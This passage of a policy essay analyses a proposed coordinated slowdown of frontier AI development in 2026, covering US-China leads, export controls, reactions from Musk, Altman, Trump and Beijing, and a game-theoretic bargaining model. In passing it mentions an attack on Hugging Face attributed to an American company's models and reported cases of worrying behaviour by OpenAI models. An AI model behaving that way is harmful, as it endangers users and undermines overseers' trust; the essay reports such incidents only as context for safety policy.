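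He therefore wants to lengthen the lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also called for action against unauthorized distillation and for stronger security at AI companies. A Chinese state newspaper's report, republished by Sputnik as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), quotes him as believing that these measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

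This is the argument for security as a chain, with export controls added, made by the head of a frontier developer.

A lead of four to eight months, the range that best fits the 2026 estimates, does not give America an extra year or two. To see how much time the controls would have to add, suppose America is six months ahead and slows down just enough to reach critical models at the same time as China. China advances either at its usual speed or, because of the controls, at 80% of that speed.

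| Time until America reaches critical models if it doesn't slow down | Delay it can afford if China isn't slowed | Delay it can afford if China runs at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 6 months | 16.5 months |

Controls help more when critical models are further away, because they have more time to slow China down. With these numbers, America can take an extra year only if those models are at least 18 months away. To take two extra years at that distance, it would need controls that cut China's speed to about 57%. Amodei's warning about a botnet covered the next 6 to 12 months. If he considers that level of capability critical, his plan would probably give him less time than he wants unless China slowed down too.

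If China stole America's newest model at the start and drew level, every figure in the last column would fall by 7.5 months. A country that had planned to slow down for nine months would have only six weeks to do so.

The rule also depends heavily on how one measures the lead. Judging by the disagreement over Kimi K3, the choice of index alone could more than double the permitted slowdown. A company that wanted to keep racing could choose the shorter estimate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "who leads in AI?" has no single answer. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and weapons. He thinks the leads that matter are those in particular abilities that change what one country can do to the other.

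Amodei also writes that US companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run. Shultz calls this patently untrue and points out that OpenAI admitted to six more cases of worrying behavior by its models that same week. He adds that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. The Hugging Face attack, which Amodei gives as one reason for slowing down, came from an American company's models. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that American companies are preventing such risks.

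### His competitors agree

Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later and said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access. That evening Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was right.

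Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic was still preparing to go public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) uses this to question whether Amodei should have so much say over the pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, had two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor, accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

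This suspicion has some merit, because a leader can gain from a slowdown that applies equally to everyone. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both halve their speed. The second now needs six months to reach the first's current level, which gives the first longer to win customers with the better product. But this can't explain why Musk, Altman and Hassabis all agreed, since at most one company can be in front. It is more likely that they were at least partly worried about the same dangers, though each may have thought he was about to take the lead or expected nothing to come of it. Agreeing was also easy, because none of the three had promised to slow down by any particular amount.

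### Washington refuses, then asks for evaluators

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On regulation, he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

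Trump could make a joint slowdown much harder. Leicht thinks the government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between competitors, then write their agreement into law so that none could defect. If even one major developer kept racing, he says, almost as much risk would remain. Some people argue that Trump could use antitrust law to block any coordination between the companies. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of work with evaluators and on security, but competition law is meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to develop products more slowly.

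The companies would also have to agree on what to slow down. They could limit what models can do, the computing power used in training, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Each choice would hurt some developers more than others. For example, a limit on computing power would favor a company with better methods.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought serious legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. That autumn, the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The White House thus came to support the part of his plan that lets outsiders observe the companies. This is a real change from September, when Trump dismissed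 the need for regulation, but the accord does not require anyone to develop AI more slowly.

### The second essay and the autumn's new models

In the second essay, published in November, Amodei proposed that American AI law should rest on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- they must test the models and undergo audits;
- evaluators must have permanent access inside the companies;
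- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the development of its successors;
- developers must pace the frontier more generally.

He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He asks more of governments here than in his policy essay earlier that year, which was mostly about controlling releases. A speed limit would apply to research inside the company, where most of the danger from automated AI research would arise.

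By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said the company had also taken first steps toward following the five principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Meanwhile the companies kept releasing stronger models. Google DeepMind opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on October 28, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index. Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18 and was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, by Artificial Analysis' count. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the test's standard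 version the same month, up from under 1% for the best models in March.

These releases give no sign of a slowdown, but they do not prove that the companies ignored their own proposal. A model released in November may have finished most of its training before September, and Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast under pacing. A company could also slow its most dangerous research while releasing models it had already built. However, METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which the AI Futures Project used in November, is evidence against a slowdown.

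### Did the lead make anyone readier to slow down?

Amodei treats a lead as a reason to slow down. His rule allows American companies to slow by as much as they are ahead, so a longer lead permits a longer slowdown. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he repeats the point in his second essay, arguing that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. This is better evidence for link 4 (that the leader uses its lead for safety) than anything the companies had published before. Unlike Chhabra in July, Amodei has explained what he would do with a longer lead.

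But this lead belongs to the whole American industry. Anthropic did not slow down alone, despite its lead over its American competitors. It took only the first step by itself, which requires some staff time and some loss of privacy but no delay. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, reports an earlier Anthropic statement that a pause by one company would change which company leads without creating the missing wider deliberation. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

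A company would prefer to slow down with others because it could lose its lead by slowing down alone. In the spring, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking lasted at most 23 days, so a longer slowdown would have put OpenAI ahead. If all the American developers slow down together, they can instead use their lead over China, which is four to eight months, or roughly five to ten times as long. Protecting models from Chinese thieves helps create that time, but on this evidence the companies can use it for safety only if they first agree among themselves to slow down.

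Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He is more troubled by the strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company puts pressure on others to copy its good practices. For example, Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

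Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic thereby draws others into racing toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei grants in a footnote that a company can still influence its competitors from second place, though less strongly. This weakens the case for staying in front. Mowshowitz's argument also bears on link 6 (that rivals do not cancel the gain), because a leader can make its rivals hurry without threatening them, just by showing what is possible and how much money it can make.

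OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale may be the largest concrete sacrifice announced that week, though it could also have had business reasons. By Karpf's account, OpenAI was behind Anthropic at the time. This continued the pattern from earlier in the year, in which a company slowed down after an accident rather than because it was comfortably ahead.

### Why Beijing objected

China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Stan points out that the commerce ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as American policy. The proposal to slow down was not American policy, because Washington had rejected that part of the plan before Beijing refused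 it.

The Chinese critics quoted in the state press objected mostly to the combination of demands. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecommunications policy, said Amodei accepted that pacing would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from Chinese open-source models, which compete with Anthropic on cost and performance, and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes the commercial accusation in its headline. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and chose its experts, but Xiang is right that Amodei wants both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. Someone who agrees with Amodei's reasons still has to explain why China would accept the plan.

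The day after the essay appeared, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu expressed a similar distrust in a personal blog post, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes at length. He expected AI to match or surpass his own specialized work within a year. He kept building it because other companies would do so anyway, and felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thought everyone should have cheap and open access to it. One researcher's post is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but Liu described the reaction that critics of a protected lead predict, since he was trying to catch up partly because a closed American company might stay ahead.

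Bauschard goes further, arguing that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts much the same behavior and tries to use it as a basis for stability.

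Some signs from China were less hostile. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Singer thinks China's refusal reflects current politics more than a permanent position, and that it could change as Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

The governments also managed some cooperation within weeks. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The two presidents had been expected to discuss AI even before he published the first one, so the hotline is little evidence of his proposal's effect. It does show that some cooperation was still possible despite talk of a lead. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give up any advantage, so it is much easier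 to agree on than a slowdown.

### Salib's offer to China

A slowdown is a particular problem for whichever country is behind. Suppose that China is six months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. China would then need 12 months to reach America's present level, so America's lead in time would double even though the gap in capability stayed the same. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles while preserving its deterrent. But those treaties worked between two roughly equal powers, and a speed limit now would keep the trailing country behind.

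In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to pacing if it means staying in second place permanently. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten throttling, meaning measures that would hold back China's AI progress, and to trade the throttling for a mutual agreement to pace. Export controls on chips are the most obvious way to throttle.

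An example with invented numbers shows what a threat like this can and can't achieve. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to China, finishing second is worth 20 and a disaster is worth nothing. The risk of disaster is 20% in a race and 5% under an agreement. China's chance of finishing first is 30% if it races freely and 10% if the United States throttles it. Racing is then worth about 35 to China without throttling and about 22 with it.

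| What the agreement offers China | Value to China after the 5% risk | Does China accept if it could race freely? | Does it accept if the alternative is throttling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent second place (20) | 19 | No | No |
| Some chance to catch up (35) | 33 | No | Yes |
| Near equality (50) | 48 | Yes | Yes |

The threat changes China's answer only to the middle offer. It lets the United States get an agreement while giving up less, but it cannot make China accept permanent second place, even though that agreement would be much safer than the race. China might accept second place if it feared a disaster more. With a 40% risk of disaster from racing, a throttled race would be worth about 17 to China, less than the 19 it would get from staying second for good.

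Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the United States seeks a safety agreement, which leaves China with little to gain by agreeing except a lower risk of disaster. Under Salib's plan, by contrast, the United States has to be willing to lift or withhold throttling when China cooperates, or the threat won't work. In the example, that promise is worth 13 points to China. It would be hard to arrange because the United States can't take chips back once it has sold them, so it would probably have to release them in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its side of the deal.

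Judging by its earlier statements, Anthropic seems unlikely to favor such a trade. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* described the present task as mainly to avoid squandering America's advantage. A negotiator using Salib's approach would have to give up some of that advantage deliberately.

Lab security matters to both plans. If China can steal the best American models and methods, throttling its chips does less damage, which weakens the threat to do so. A protected lead therefore helps the United States bargain. But it also makes a bad offer more tempting, since a leader that feels safe may hold out for an agreement that keeps its rival second forever. The United States could instead agree to a ceiling on capability, waiting at a certain level until safety research caught up while China continued to that level. This would let China catch up, which a speed limit doesn't offer,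 but the United States would have to give up its lead.

### What three months can't settle

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether any of them has slowed its research since September. To find out, evaluators would need a record of each company's pace before then and would have to publish something about its pace since. A postponed large training run, or computers moved to safety work and kept there, would be better evidence than a gap between releases. The evaluators have only just started, so it is too early to know whether companies will let them report an embarrassing finding or a broken promise.

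The Accord's effect depends on what companies do when following it costs them money, and Amodei's five principles would need an act of Congress to bind competitors who disagree. If legislation passes and the American developers slow down together, their behavior will be a much better test of link 4 than the two essays are.

China's position is less clear because the September proposal combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind. China's ministries might have been rejecting a slowdown on any terms, or only those measures. The US government could find out by offering an agreement that lets China catch up at least part of the way, but by early December it had not publicly offered one.
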